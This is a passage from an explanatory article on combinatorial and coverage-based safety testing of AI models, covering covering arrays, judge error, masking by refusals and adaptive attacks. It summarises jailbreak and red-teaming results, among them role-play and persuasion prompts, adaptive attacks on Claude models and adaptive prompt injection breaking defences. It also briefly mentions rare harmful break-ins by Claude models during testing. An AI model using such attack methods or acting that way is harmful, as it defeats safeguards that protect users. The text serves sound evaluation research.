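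Testers can reach that minimum by keeping the nine old tests and copying the three typed ones, replacing typing with video. Those three tests contain each language, tool and kind of history once, so the copies cover all nine new pairs. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2019), in *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, call this method augmentation. In general, testers copy the tests that contain the expanded factor's least-used value and change that value to the new one.

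Suppose the developer instead adds a fifth factor with three values, such as reply format (text, speech or pictures). Each new value can appear with any of the 12 old values, which makes 36 new pairs.

| Change to the model | New pairs | Fewest tests covering all pairs | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 81 |
| Video as a fourth channel | 9 | 12 | 108 |
| Fifth factor with three values | 36 | 11 | 243 |

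The fifth factor adds four times as many pairs as video but needs one fewer test. Every test must include some form of reply, so most of the new pairs fit into tests the developer needs anyway. But each test can use only one channel, so tests with video can't cover any of the old channels' pairs.

The figure of 11 comes from *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019), which lists the known minimum sizes. Six or seven three-valued factors need 12 tests, eight or nine need 13, and ten need 14, even though ten such factors have 59,049 configurations.

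A developer who keeps the old nine tests needs 12 tests in total to cover the fifth factor, instead of 11. Each form of reply has to appear with every old value, and any two of the nine tests share a value, so no three of them contain all the old values. Testers can divide the nine into three suitable groups of three, give each group a different form of reply, and add one test to each group for the values it lacks. The extra test is probably worth running, because keeping the old nine lets the developer compare results for the same configurations across releases.

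The general formula shows why testing at higher strengths takes more work. If a model has k factors with v values each, adding another factor with v values creates C(k, t − 1) × vᵗ new t-way combinations. C(k, t − 1) is the number of ways to choose t − 1 existing factors to combine with the new one, and vᵗ is the number of combinations of values those t factors can take. With three values per factor, adding a fifth factor creates 4 × 9 = 36 new pairs and 6 × 27 = 162 new triples, raising the total number of triples from 108 to 270.

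On-off tools add much less testing. Adding an eleventh tool to the model with five languages, three channels and ten tools doubles the number of configurations to 30,720 and adds 56 pairs of settings to the existing 355, but the number of tests can stay at 15. The design described earlier gives each tool its own on-off pattern across the tests, and 50 patterns satisfy its rules, so it can handle up to 50 tools.

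Testers don't usually have to build these lists themselves. Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* counts 21,964 ready-made arrays in NIST's library, but warns that some are substantially larger than the smallest known. Even a small example can be longer than necessary. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, puts the pairwise list for five inputs with three values each at 15 tests, four more than the minimum.

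### Why retraining means rerunning old tests

If a developer connects a new tool without changing the model, old test results should still hold when a user leaves the tool off. In the 15-test design, the new tool is on in five tests, so the developer needs to run only those five.

Teaching a model to understand video usually takes further training, which adjusts the weights the model uses to answer requests. The model uses the same weights for typed requests, so a change that helps with video can also weaken refusals of typed requests, as the Uni-SafeBench results suggest. After such training, the developer has to run all 12 tests, not just the three with video. With 1,000 seed requests, that means judging 12,000 responses instead of 3,000.

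Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe software projects that recorded real transactions and replayed them after changes to the code. A chat model's developer can do the same with stored requests and recordings, but old prompts become less useful over time. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASTRAL* that published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may then refuse those prompts without being any safer on similar ones. Prompts also go out of date. In one widely used collection, only one of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl.

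Developers need a fixed, private set of test requests for comparing versions and a fresh set for each release. If a new version does well on the fixed set but badly on the fresh one, it may have learned the old requests rather than the general rule.

### Measuring what an existing suite covers

Most developers already have a large collection of safety tests and won't want to replace it with a covering array. They can instead use a program to measure the collection's coverage, which is the share of possible t-way combinations that appear in at least one test.

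Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give a small example with four on-off factors, which have 24 possible pairs of values. The tests cover 19 of them, or 79%, but coverage is uneven. Two pairs of factors have all four of their value combinations covered, and one has only two. Because the average doesn't show this variation, Kuhn and colleagues also report the lowest coverage for any set of factors.

NASA engineers wrote nearly 7,500 tests for a spacecraft's software, using their own judgement about what to include. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists the coverage of those tests and of other conventionally written test suites.

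| Suite | Pairs | Triples | Four-way | Five-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics (best of six suites) | 65% | 39% | – | – |
| Data analytics (worst of six suites) | 12% | 1% | – | – |

Even thousands of careful tests missed 6% of the spacecraft software's pairs. The aircraft tests show that experienced engineers can do very well without a covering array, but counting a suite's tests is not enough to tell whether it is good.

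The same calculation applies to a chat model. The nine tests that start from a typed English default and change one factor at a time cover 30 of the 54 pairs (56%) and 28 of the 108 triples (26%). Running ten times as many requests in those nine configurations would not raise either figure.

The developer can keep the existing tests and cover the 24 missing pairs with five more. Each missing pair consists of two non-default values, so the new tests only need to cover every pair of values for four factors with two values each. In the digit codes of the nine-test table, they could be 1111, 1222, 2122, 2212 and 2221.

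For ordinary software, testers can also measure what share of the program's code their tests run. This is much less useful for a neural network, which runs largely the same code on every input, with mainly the calculated numbers changing. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a project with Virginia Tech that instead measures coverage of the conditions a system may meet, such as fog, pedestrians and road markings for a self-driving car. These measurements depend on the list of conditions, so they can't reveal a hazard involving a condition that nobody listed.

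### Covering styles and orders in language models

Ugarte and colleagues used this kind of grid to write safety tests automatically. Their tool, ASTRAL, combines 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang or role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). A language model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in total. The researchers sent these prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and compared the results with those from 1,260 prompts taken at random from an existing dataset, 90 for each category.

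ASTRAL's best version drew 1,126 unsafe answers, about 13% of all responses. For five of the seven models, at least two of its three versions drew more than twice as many unsafe answers as the existing dataset. For the other two, Vicuna and Llama 3, even the best version drew only 31% and 22% more. Letting the prompt writer search recent news increased unsafe answers by Llama 2, the oldest model, from 21 to 54, but made little difference to the OpenAI models. In a separate check, the automated judge recognised 90% of unsafe answers.

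It is hard to tell how much of ASTRAL's success came from covering combinations, because its prompt writer also had access to 280 examples that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, while the comparison prompts were a random sample. A fairer comparison would give the same examples to a prompt writer that ignored styles and persuasion techniques.

Ugarte and colleagues found that role-play was the most effective style against five of the seven models when the prompt writer could search the news, while no persuasion technique stood out overall. These are main effects. The experiment included every combination of factors, but they don't report whether some styles are especially effective for some categories. Their 15 prompts for each pair of category and style could give a rough answer.

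ASTRAL can also use pairwise testing when the full grid becomes too large. Its three factors need only 84 combinations to cover every pair, a fifth of the 420 the researchers ran. The researchers want to add language next. Five languages would raise the full grid to 2,100 combinations, but 84 would still cover every pair.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested how the order of answers affects a model in multiple-choice exams. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but the researchers used six, chosen as a sequence covering array so that any three answers appear in every possible relative order. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each question in its original form and in these six orders, and counted the model as inconsistent on a question if it ever switched to a different answer.

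The model was inconsistent on 678 of 1,465 questions, or 46%. The rate ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. High accuracy didn't guarantee consistency, since the model got 88% of the marketing questions right in their original order.

For four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 reorderings. The six from the array found between 78% and 100% of the inconsistent questions, depending on the subject, with about a quarter of the work. But the researchers didn't try six orders chosen at random, which might have done nearly as well. If the model's answer changes in five of the 23 reorderings, six random ones have an 82% chance of including at least one of those five. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so some of the inconsistency wasn't caused by reordering.

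### Coverage inside the model

A covering array includes only the conditions that testers list. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which of the model's internal patterns a set of prompts activates. It first records the model's internal state in the middle layers for 100 harmful prompts, then uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which those states vary most. It treats each direction as a safety concept, and a prompt activates a concept if it moves the model's state far enough in that direction.

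RACC scores a set of prompts in six ways. One score is the share of the 64 concepts that at least one prompt activates. Another applies pairwise coverage to these concepts inside the model, counting how many of the 2,016 possible pairs at least one prompt activates together. The others measure how strongly prompts activate the concepts, which concepts dominate, and how widely the prompts spread across typical and unusual combinations.

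A useful score should rise when testers add successful attacks and barely change when they add irrelevant prompts. Wei and colleagues used this test on three open models to compare RACC with older measures that count active neurons. The table shows the average change in each score when they added prompts to a set from the ORBench collection.

| Prompts added | Neuron measures | RACC |
|---|---|---|
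| Harmless requests | +43% | +3% |
| Reworded copies of harmful requests | +22% | +7% |
| More harmful requests | +8% | +11% |
| Successful attacks | +13% | +18% |

The neuron measures gave harmless requests the highest scores, so a tester who tried to maximise them would fill the test suite with irrelevant prompts. RACC put the four groups in a sensible order. It also helped filter a pool of prompts from another collection, half of them useful and half harmless or repetitive. When RACC was used to choose half of the batches, 70% of the chosen prompts were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

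RACC also has limitations. The first 100 prompts determine which concepts it can measure, and scores fell by a quarter when the test prompts covered different kinds of harm from those 100. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts, but it also means that a hazard missing from the first 100 prompts may barely affect the score. The pairwise score wasn't useful for Qwen because the original prompts already activated practically every pair. When a pair of concepts is missing, the tester learns only that two mathematical directions never occurred together, not what prompt to write. Outside testers usually can't use the method on closed models because it needs access to the models' internal states.

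### Predicting combinations that nobody ran

Testers could also run all the small combinations and use the results to predict the results of larger ones. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TESTIFAI* on four systems that recognise things in pictures, such as traffic signs, and one that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. They altered the inputs at five levels of severity in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, such as blurring a picture or adding typing errors.

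Three alterations, each absent or at one of five levels, make 216 configurations. One has no alteration, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two alterations and trains a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate accuracy in the other 125.

TestifAI needs the pairs because alterations often interact. If they acted independently, no predictor would be necessary. A system that is right 90% of the time with one alteration, 80% with another and 70% with a third would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time with all three.

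Arif and colleagues report an overall error of less than 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the system under test. The error was larger where all three alterations were severe, reaching 10.9 percentage points in the worst case. Results from small combinations also gave better predictions than the same number of results chosen at random. Four alterations give 1,296 configurations, of which only 171 have two alterations or fewer.

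An error of several percentage points matters more in safety testing. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, a forecast that is off by 5 points could miss a tripling of that rate. Nobody has shown that the method works on chat models, where the conditions to test are often separate alternatives, such as languages or tools, rather than degrees of blur.

The method also relies on tests of pairs to show something about how triples will behave. The data theft that needs three capabilities doesn't appear when only two are present, so a predictor trained on tests of pairs would have no basis for predicting it. Predictions like these can help testers decide which larger combinations to test first, but they are a poor reason to skip a combination that could cause severe harm.

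## Where does combinatorial testing break down for AI models?

A covering array guarantees only that certain combinations of settings appear in the tests. Testers need further assumptions to conclude that a model which passes handles those combinations safely, and these assumptions suit ordinary software much better than chat models. TestifAI's forecasts also depend on this conclusion.

### Conditions that nobody listed or controlled

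An array can combine only the factors that testers put into it. *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues, says that people mostly list these factors by hand, and that the work is error-prone and has no firm rules to guide it. The paper also describes iTree, a program for ordinary software that learns which settings matter by tracking which code runs. Like other methods based on code coverage, iTree would reveal little about a neural network.

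The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, is an easy factor to miss. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that kept users' requests the same while varying the system prompt across eight families, each at three levels of clarity and in three variants. According to its title, a system prompt changes how readily a model refuses more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A refusal rate measured under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another. Adding the eight families to the nine-test table as a fifth factor would raise the minimum number of tests to 8 × 3 = 24.

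Testers can't always set a factor, even when they have listed it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false tool results in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In one kind of test, the airline's booking tool reported a change that it hadn't made. An agent could discover this by looking up the booking again, but the agent decided whether and when to look. One model saw the unchanged booking before relying on the false report in all 29 of its runs, and another never saw it in 30 runs. Even when the same model repeated the same case, the timing of the contradicting evidence varied between runs in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs.

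Agents relied on the false report in 101 of the main runs, but the agent had seen the true booking beforehand in only 17 of those. A tester who assumed that the agent saw the true booking in every run would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the booking in the other 84.

Testers can address this by calculating coverage from logs of what happened instead of from the test plan, then running more tests for any combination the agent avoided. Factors that nobody has listed are harder to cover, though incidents and red teamers add to the list over time. Wei and colleagues' coverage measure might also expose some gaps that nobody has named yet.

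### Small changes in wording

Each value in an array stands for a class of inputs. "Typed English", for example, stands for every request anyone could type in English. NIST says its method depends on testers dividing the inputs into classes properly. For a pressure reading, they can often do this by finding the threshold at which the program's behaviour changes. But nobody knows where such boundaries lie among the possible wordings of a request to a chat model.

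In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 97 harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then generated 1,836 variants, for example by swapping in near-synonyms, paraphrasing, or changing the social group mentioned. In 167 cases, a model had refused the original request and the researchers had at least one variant to test. In 11 of those cases, a variant drew a harmful answer that human reviewers confirmed. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another in all five runs.

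The researchers confirmed only 19 such answers in about 3,400 tests, or about one in 180, so testing a single wording of each request would probably have missed most of them. The true number may be higher, because people reviewed only the responses that automated judges had flagged.

Even a change in formatting can change a model's answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives the example of a model that switched from the right answer to a wrong one when the heading "Answers" appeared in capitals.

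A class can also mix risky and safe inputs. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) describes an experiment that varies both the type of treatment and the slant of the question. The risky questions favour an alternative treatment or doubt a proven one. If testers grouped questions only by type of treatment, each class would contain both risky and safe questions.

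The best reply is to treat each class as a population and sample from it. If 300 varied requests in one configuration all draw safe answers, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests is below 1%, provided the 300 are a fair sample. They still can't rule out that one particular wording fails every time.

### How many tries a rare failure needs

Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time a tester runs the same test. But a chat model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

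Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict on 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% still changed over five runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge that classified the responses.

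Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of tries. The chance of missing it in n tries is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching such a failure in each of nine configurations therefore needs 9 × 299 = 2,691 tries. If all nine had such a failure, the chance of catching all of them would still be only 0.95⁹, or 63%.

An array reduces the number of tries needed to find failures that depend on only one condition. Speech appears in three of the nine tests, so running each test 100 times takes 900 tries, 300 of them with speech. Those 300 tries give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that speech alone causes 1% of the time.

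Testers also have to decide whether to repeat the same request or send different ones. If every request has a 1% chance of failing, sending a thousand different requests once each will almost certainly reveal the problem. But if only one of those requests can fail, and it does so in 1% of tries, the same thousand tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it.

Larsen recommends about ten runs per request when the temperature varies. For Llama 3.1 8B, that was enough to identify the model's usual verdict more than 97% of the time. But the usual verdict is the wrong measure if a user can ask again. A request that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time would almost always pass a majority vote over ten runs, yet someone who tried it 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

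Some failures look random only because testers haven't found the condition that causes them. The break-ins by Claude models were so rare that testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet severely harmful actions became common once Anthropic recreated the main conditions. Before running thousands of repeats, testers should therefore try to reproduce the circumstances of any rare failure they have already seen.

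### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, whether a response is harmful or harmless. For 1,000 responses, the expected results are:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged responses, about 16%, are harmful. The error rate is realistic, since even Omni-SafetyBench's five-model vote differed from human judgments on about 10% of harm labels.

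If the judge mislabels 10% of both failures and safe results, testers would report a failure rate of 11.6% for a configuration whose true rate is 2%. They would report 13.2% for one whose true rate is 4%, so they would have trouble seeing that the second is twice as dangerous. Repeating the tests doesn't remove the judge's errors. In 299 tries of a configuration that fails 1% of the time, there would be about three real failures and about 30 false alarms.

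Real tests have produced figures even lower than 16%. In the experiment by Moshood and colleagues, three automated judges voted on each response and flagged 312 apparent failures, but people confirmed only the 19 already mentioned, or 6%. About half of the 312 rewordings no longer asked for anything harmful, so the model was right to answer them. In a general sample of the rewordings, 89% had kept their harmful meaning, so looking only at apparent failures had picked out a disproportionate share of the faulty ones.

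In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that about 22% were. The researchers then tested four other judges, which were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response, the kind of attack and the topic.

Using several judges helps, but the result depends on the rule for combining their votes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a panel of five models and counted a response as harmful only if at least four agreed. On the same 6,840 responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20% as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful.

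If testers know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct for its errors. In the example, the reported rate equals 10% plus 0.8 times the true rate, so subtracting 10 points from 11.6% and dividing by 0.8 gives the true rate of 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a fuller method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of responses.

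Those differences can create false effects in a test of combinations. Suppose the true rate is 2% in both English and Swahili, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless English responses and 15% of harmless Swahili ones. The reported rate for Swahili would be 16.5%, and a correction based on English would reduce it to 8.1%, still four times the true rate. The testers would report an effect of language that came entirely from the judge's errors. They therefore need human labels from every language and channel, and they also need labels from the combination itself before they claim an interaction.

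### Failures that need many conditions

The interaction rule comes from ordinary software, and even there it has exceptions. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports on tests of train-control software in which researchers had planted faults. Tests that covered every pair of values found 52% of the faults on average, compared with 57% for every triple and 60% for every four-way combination. In the studies that NIST collected, by contrast, four or fewer conditions were enough to explain at least 89% of failures.

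The train study's result may reflect missing factors as much as a failure of the interaction rule. The faults may have needed more than four conditions, but the four-way tests also ran only 88% of the code on average. NIST advises testers who see such a shortfall to change their input values or increase the strength of the array. The study also suggests that including timing could make the tests more effective.

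Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, asks whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. The question is still open for AI systems, but the accidents he describes fit the pattern so far. One involved two factors, a white truck and a bright sky, which together kept a car's camera from picking out the truck.

Language models do contain effects that involve many parts of the input at once. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures these effects by hiding words. For two words, the interaction is

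v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the right answer. This is the odds-scale comparison from the example of spoken Spanish, with words in place of language and speech. Larger groups of words have longer sums of the same kind.

Across 50 open models, effects that involved many words were the most sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt's template. Larger models, and models with further training on example answers, were less sensitive, but mainly because effects that involved a few words became steadier, while those that involved many words stayed unstable. The experiments tested words rather than features, and used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that unsafe answers need many features. But they give a reason to doubt that a bigger model will automatically fit the interaction rule better.

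Small influences could also add up. In a hypothetical example, ten mild conditions each weaken a model's refusal slightly, and any five of them together make it comply. An array of strength four might miss this, but a single test with all ten conditions on would reveal it, unless one condition stops the others from having any effect. Adding such a test to any array takes little extra work.

### Refusals that hide the rest of a test

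Software testers call this problem "masking". Yilmaz and colleagues give the example of a program's help option, which displays a menu and then exits. A test that turns on help and nine other options contains 45 pairs of options, but it shows almost nothing about how the other nine work together.

A refusal can have the same effect, because the model may refuse over one obviously alarming word, whatever else the test contains. In ordinary software, masking often begins with a crash, so the tester at least knows something is wrong. When a model refuses, the test passes, and the tester counts every combination in it as safe.

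Suppose a model refuses anything that arrives as text in an image. Three of the nine tests in the earlier table use that channel, and the model will pass all three by refusing. Those tests also contain nine pairs that don't involve the channel, such as Spanish with the email tool. Each pair appears only once in the table, so the tests don't show how the model handles those nine pairs in typed or spoken requests.

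Safety tests are prone to masking because of how people write them. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that words with openly negative or sensitive meanings are unusually common in safety datasets. Larsen found that requests with obvious harmful keywords drew more consistent refusals, although the correlation was weak (0.18). *VLSBench* (2024) reports the same problem in older tests that combine pictures and text. Nearly all the harmful pairs were also harmful when judged by text alone, so a model could pass without using the picture.

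Li and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one of which reasons at length before answering. When a harmful picture came with an openly harmful typed request, both versions refused about 98% of the time. When the typed instruction was neutral and only the picture revealed the harm, the standard version refused 93% of the time and the reasoning version 51%. The two versions would have looked equally safe if only the first test had been run.

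One remedy is to repeat passing tests with the obvious cue removed or moved to another input. Testers can also copy the three image tests and change the channel to typing, which restores the nine hidden pairs. Yilmaz and colleagues' *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* (2011) describes a program that does something similar for ordinary software. After each round of tests, it checks for signs of masking, works out the likely cause, and generates new tests that avoid that cause but still contain the hidden combinations.

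Sometimes no valid test can isolate the effect of a combination. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines a combination as masked by a given set of other combinations if every valid test that contains it also contains at least one from that set. For example, if a product offers Swahili only by voice, every Swahili test is also a speech test. If speech always causes a failure, no test of the finished product can show whether Swahili would cause one too. Testers would need a special version that accepts typed Swahili.

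### When someone is looking for the gap

Most software failures are accidents. A dangerous combination that ordinary users rarely reach does little harm, so testers can reasonably spend their time on more common ones. But a determined user can search for rare combinations, and needs only one dangerous combination that the tests missed, which they can then use repeatedly or share with others. An attacker can try all 72 of the 108 triples that the nine-test table leaves untested.

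Rare random failures are also more serious when someone is looking for them. If a failure occurs in 1% of tries, an attacker who makes 299 tries has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, just as a tester would.

Unlike a fixed list of tests, an attacker can also learn from each refusal. Franco compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks disguised each request with one of six ready-made templates. In the persuasion attacks, another model reframed the request once, without seeing any reply. In the adaptive attacks, the attacking model revised the request based on the target's replies. The table shows the share of attempts that the panel of judges confirmed as successful.

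| Model | Fixed templates | One persuasive rewrite | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 7.63% | 8.75% |

The first and last columns aren't directly comparable, because each template counted as a separate attempt, while each adaptive search counted as one attempt however many revisions it took. But even if every template success involved a different request, templates worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Adaptive search still did far better, and it usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

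Defences can also do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences with low failure rates against fixed hidden instructions failed in up to half of cases when the attacks adapted. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the failure rate across all cases would probably be lower.

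Testers can search adaptively too. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a program that uses a judge's scores of earlier responses to choose later inputs. Such a search may find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many attacks owed part of their apparent success to judge errors. A separate panel, or human reviewers, should therefore check the results.

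A covering array is still useful as a set of starting points for an adaptive search. Without them, the search may spend all its time on the first weakness it finds, perhaps in typed English. Starting one search from each of the array's nine tests would cover every pair of conditions at least once.

When such a search finds nothing, the result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the one used in the search. Franco had to use a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, because the one used on the other two Claude models was no longer the strongest available. Some of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may therefore come from the better attacker.

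## Can dangerous interactions be prevented by design?

Attackers can keep looking for dangerous combinations long after testers have stopped. Developers can leave fewer of them to find by designing a product so that some combinations can't occur, or so that a fixed rule determines what happens when they do. Software engineers have long used both approaches, but these are harder to apply to AI models because nobody can write down everything a model is supposed to do.

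### Why good parts can make a bad whole

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts machine learning with a program that prepares tax returns. One part works out income, another works out deductions, and another writes the return. Each part has a specification that determines whether its output is right for any given input. If every part is right, so is the return, and correcting a mistake in one part should never make the program less accurate.

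A learned component has no such specification. Developers use machine learning because they can't write one, and they judge the component by how often it does well on a set of examples. If two components are each right 95% of the time, a system that works only when both are right could work anywhere from 90% to 95% of the time. This range assumes that each component does as well inside the system as it did on the test examples.

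Kästner and colleagues' main example is a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it finds, with a confidence score for each. A language model turns those words into 500 plausible sentences without access to the photograph, and a ranking model picks the sentence that best fits the photograph. For one photograph of a teddy bear, the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer".

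The picture contained no computer, so researchers removed "computer" from the detector's list by hand and gave full confidence to everything that was in the picture. The new caption was worse, because it described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear when the picture contained no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person in glasses than to a bear in glasses.

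TikTok's engineers ran into a similar problem when they trained a moderation model on two mixtures of data with the same total budget (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*). The model trained with more transcription practice had a lower transcription error rate on a multilingual test, 20% instead of 30%. But it was worse at finding sexual content, scoring 0.46 instead of 0.57 on a scale where 1 means that every violation ranks above every harmless item.

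### Isolation and resolution

Kästner and colleagues illustrate the two remedies with a pair of plugins for WordPress, a blogging program. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with the weather, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the last two characters of the weather tag, so the weather plugin no longer detects the tag.

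Isolation limits what features can do to each other. WordPress lets some plugins change only one part of a page, such as the header, so they can't disturb a plugin that works on the blog post. Android keeps each app away from other apps' files. But isolated features can't cooperate, and users often want them to. Isolation also wouldn't help the weather and smiley plugins, because both have to edit the post.

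Resolution means deciding in advance which feature wins a conflict. Running the weather plugin first would solve the problem, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A default rule also covers conflicts that nobody foresaw. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each give a different speed, and the car can always use the lowest. Telephone engineers worked out similar rules. Zave's *About Feature Interaction* lists a paper on general principles for resolving conflicts between features that redirect calls.

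The lowest-speed rule works because every proposal is a number on the same scale and slower is usually safer. The closest equivalent for a chat model is to refuse whenever any safety check flags a request. False alarms then add up. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 3% of harmless requests, the product will refuse about 11% of them. Refusing isn't always safer either, as with the image editors that blocked requests to blur sensitive details. The rule also does nothing when no check flags the request, as happens when separate filters examine the cliff photograph and the question about where to stand.

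Features are hard to isolate inside a model because pictures, speech and tool results all pass through the same weights. Developers can more easily isolate them outside the model, by controlling what reaches it and what it is allowed to do.

### Turning every input into text

Since most safety training uses text, one obvious precaution is to convert everything else into text first. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, did this for pictures in four steps:

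1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If so, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in view so that it includes the relevant details.
4. It answers again from the description, without the picture.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, gave harmless answers to about 49% of requests that put a harmful phrase under a generated picture, and the method raised that to 86%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32%, but its figures for the eight categories average 49%, which also fits the gain it reports.) Part of the improvement came from step 4, which also tells the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way. Across all three kinds of picture in the test, the model gave harmless answers more often on average with the method than it did to typed requests without that instruction.

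Later results are less encouraging. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested captions on everyday dangers visible only in the picture. Replacing pictures with captions didn't help two of the three models and improved the third by only about 5%, because the captions often left out the small details that made the scene dangerous. A caption can still restore a model's refusal when the picture contains an obviously harmful phrase.

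Transcripts also lose information that exists only in the sound, and they can make a joke look like a threat. Ye and colleagues compared moderation based on transcripts with moderation based on audio, using TikTok content from more than 100 regions. The table uses the same scale as before. Random guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

| What the model received | Sexual content | Violence |
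|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, with the main model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Switching from transcripts to audio accounted for less than half of the gain for sexual content and very little of the gain for violence. The rest came from the extra training.

Transcribing speech and then checking the text also causes a delay, which *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts at 250 to 320 milliseconds, long enough to notice in a live conversation. The paper adds that mistranscribing "1000" as "100" could have serious consequences for a voice assistant that transfers money. A better transcriber won't necessarily solve this. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the same change of transcript made one safety judge worse and another better on some measures, so developers need to test the transcriber and the judge together.

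One way to recover what transcripts lose is to check the sound separately and combine the results using written rules. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a system with one detector for the words and another for sounds such as gunfire or a public figure's voice. A rule can then block a combination, such as a public figure's voice with misinformation. The rules have an order of priority, and developers can change them without retraining either detector.

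AudioGuard correctly identified both the sound risk and the content risk in 83% of spoken test clips, compared with 36% for Gemini 3. The test favoured AudioGuard, because Kang and colleagues kept only unsafe clips that ordinary transcript checks had missed. On another set, AudioGuard's reported accuracy was 89% for both risks together but only 79% for the sound risk alone, which is impossible if both figures come from the same clips. The rules cover only the combinations that somebody thought to write down.

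Conversion simplifies the chat model's test plan only if the model, and not just the safety check, receives the converted text in place of the original picture or recording. The channel is then no longer a factor for the model, and the nine-test example falls from 81 configurations to 27. It still needs nine tests, because each of the three languages has to appear with each of the three tools, but adding video no longer raises the number to 12. Testers also have to check the converter in every language.

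### One guard for every modality

A developer can add a guard model instead of converting the inputs. The guard is a separate model that reads the same inputs as the chat model and can block a request. This is a form of resolution, since the guard's decision overrides the chat model's. A guard that takes in every modality could in principle detect harm that arises only from a combination of inputs.

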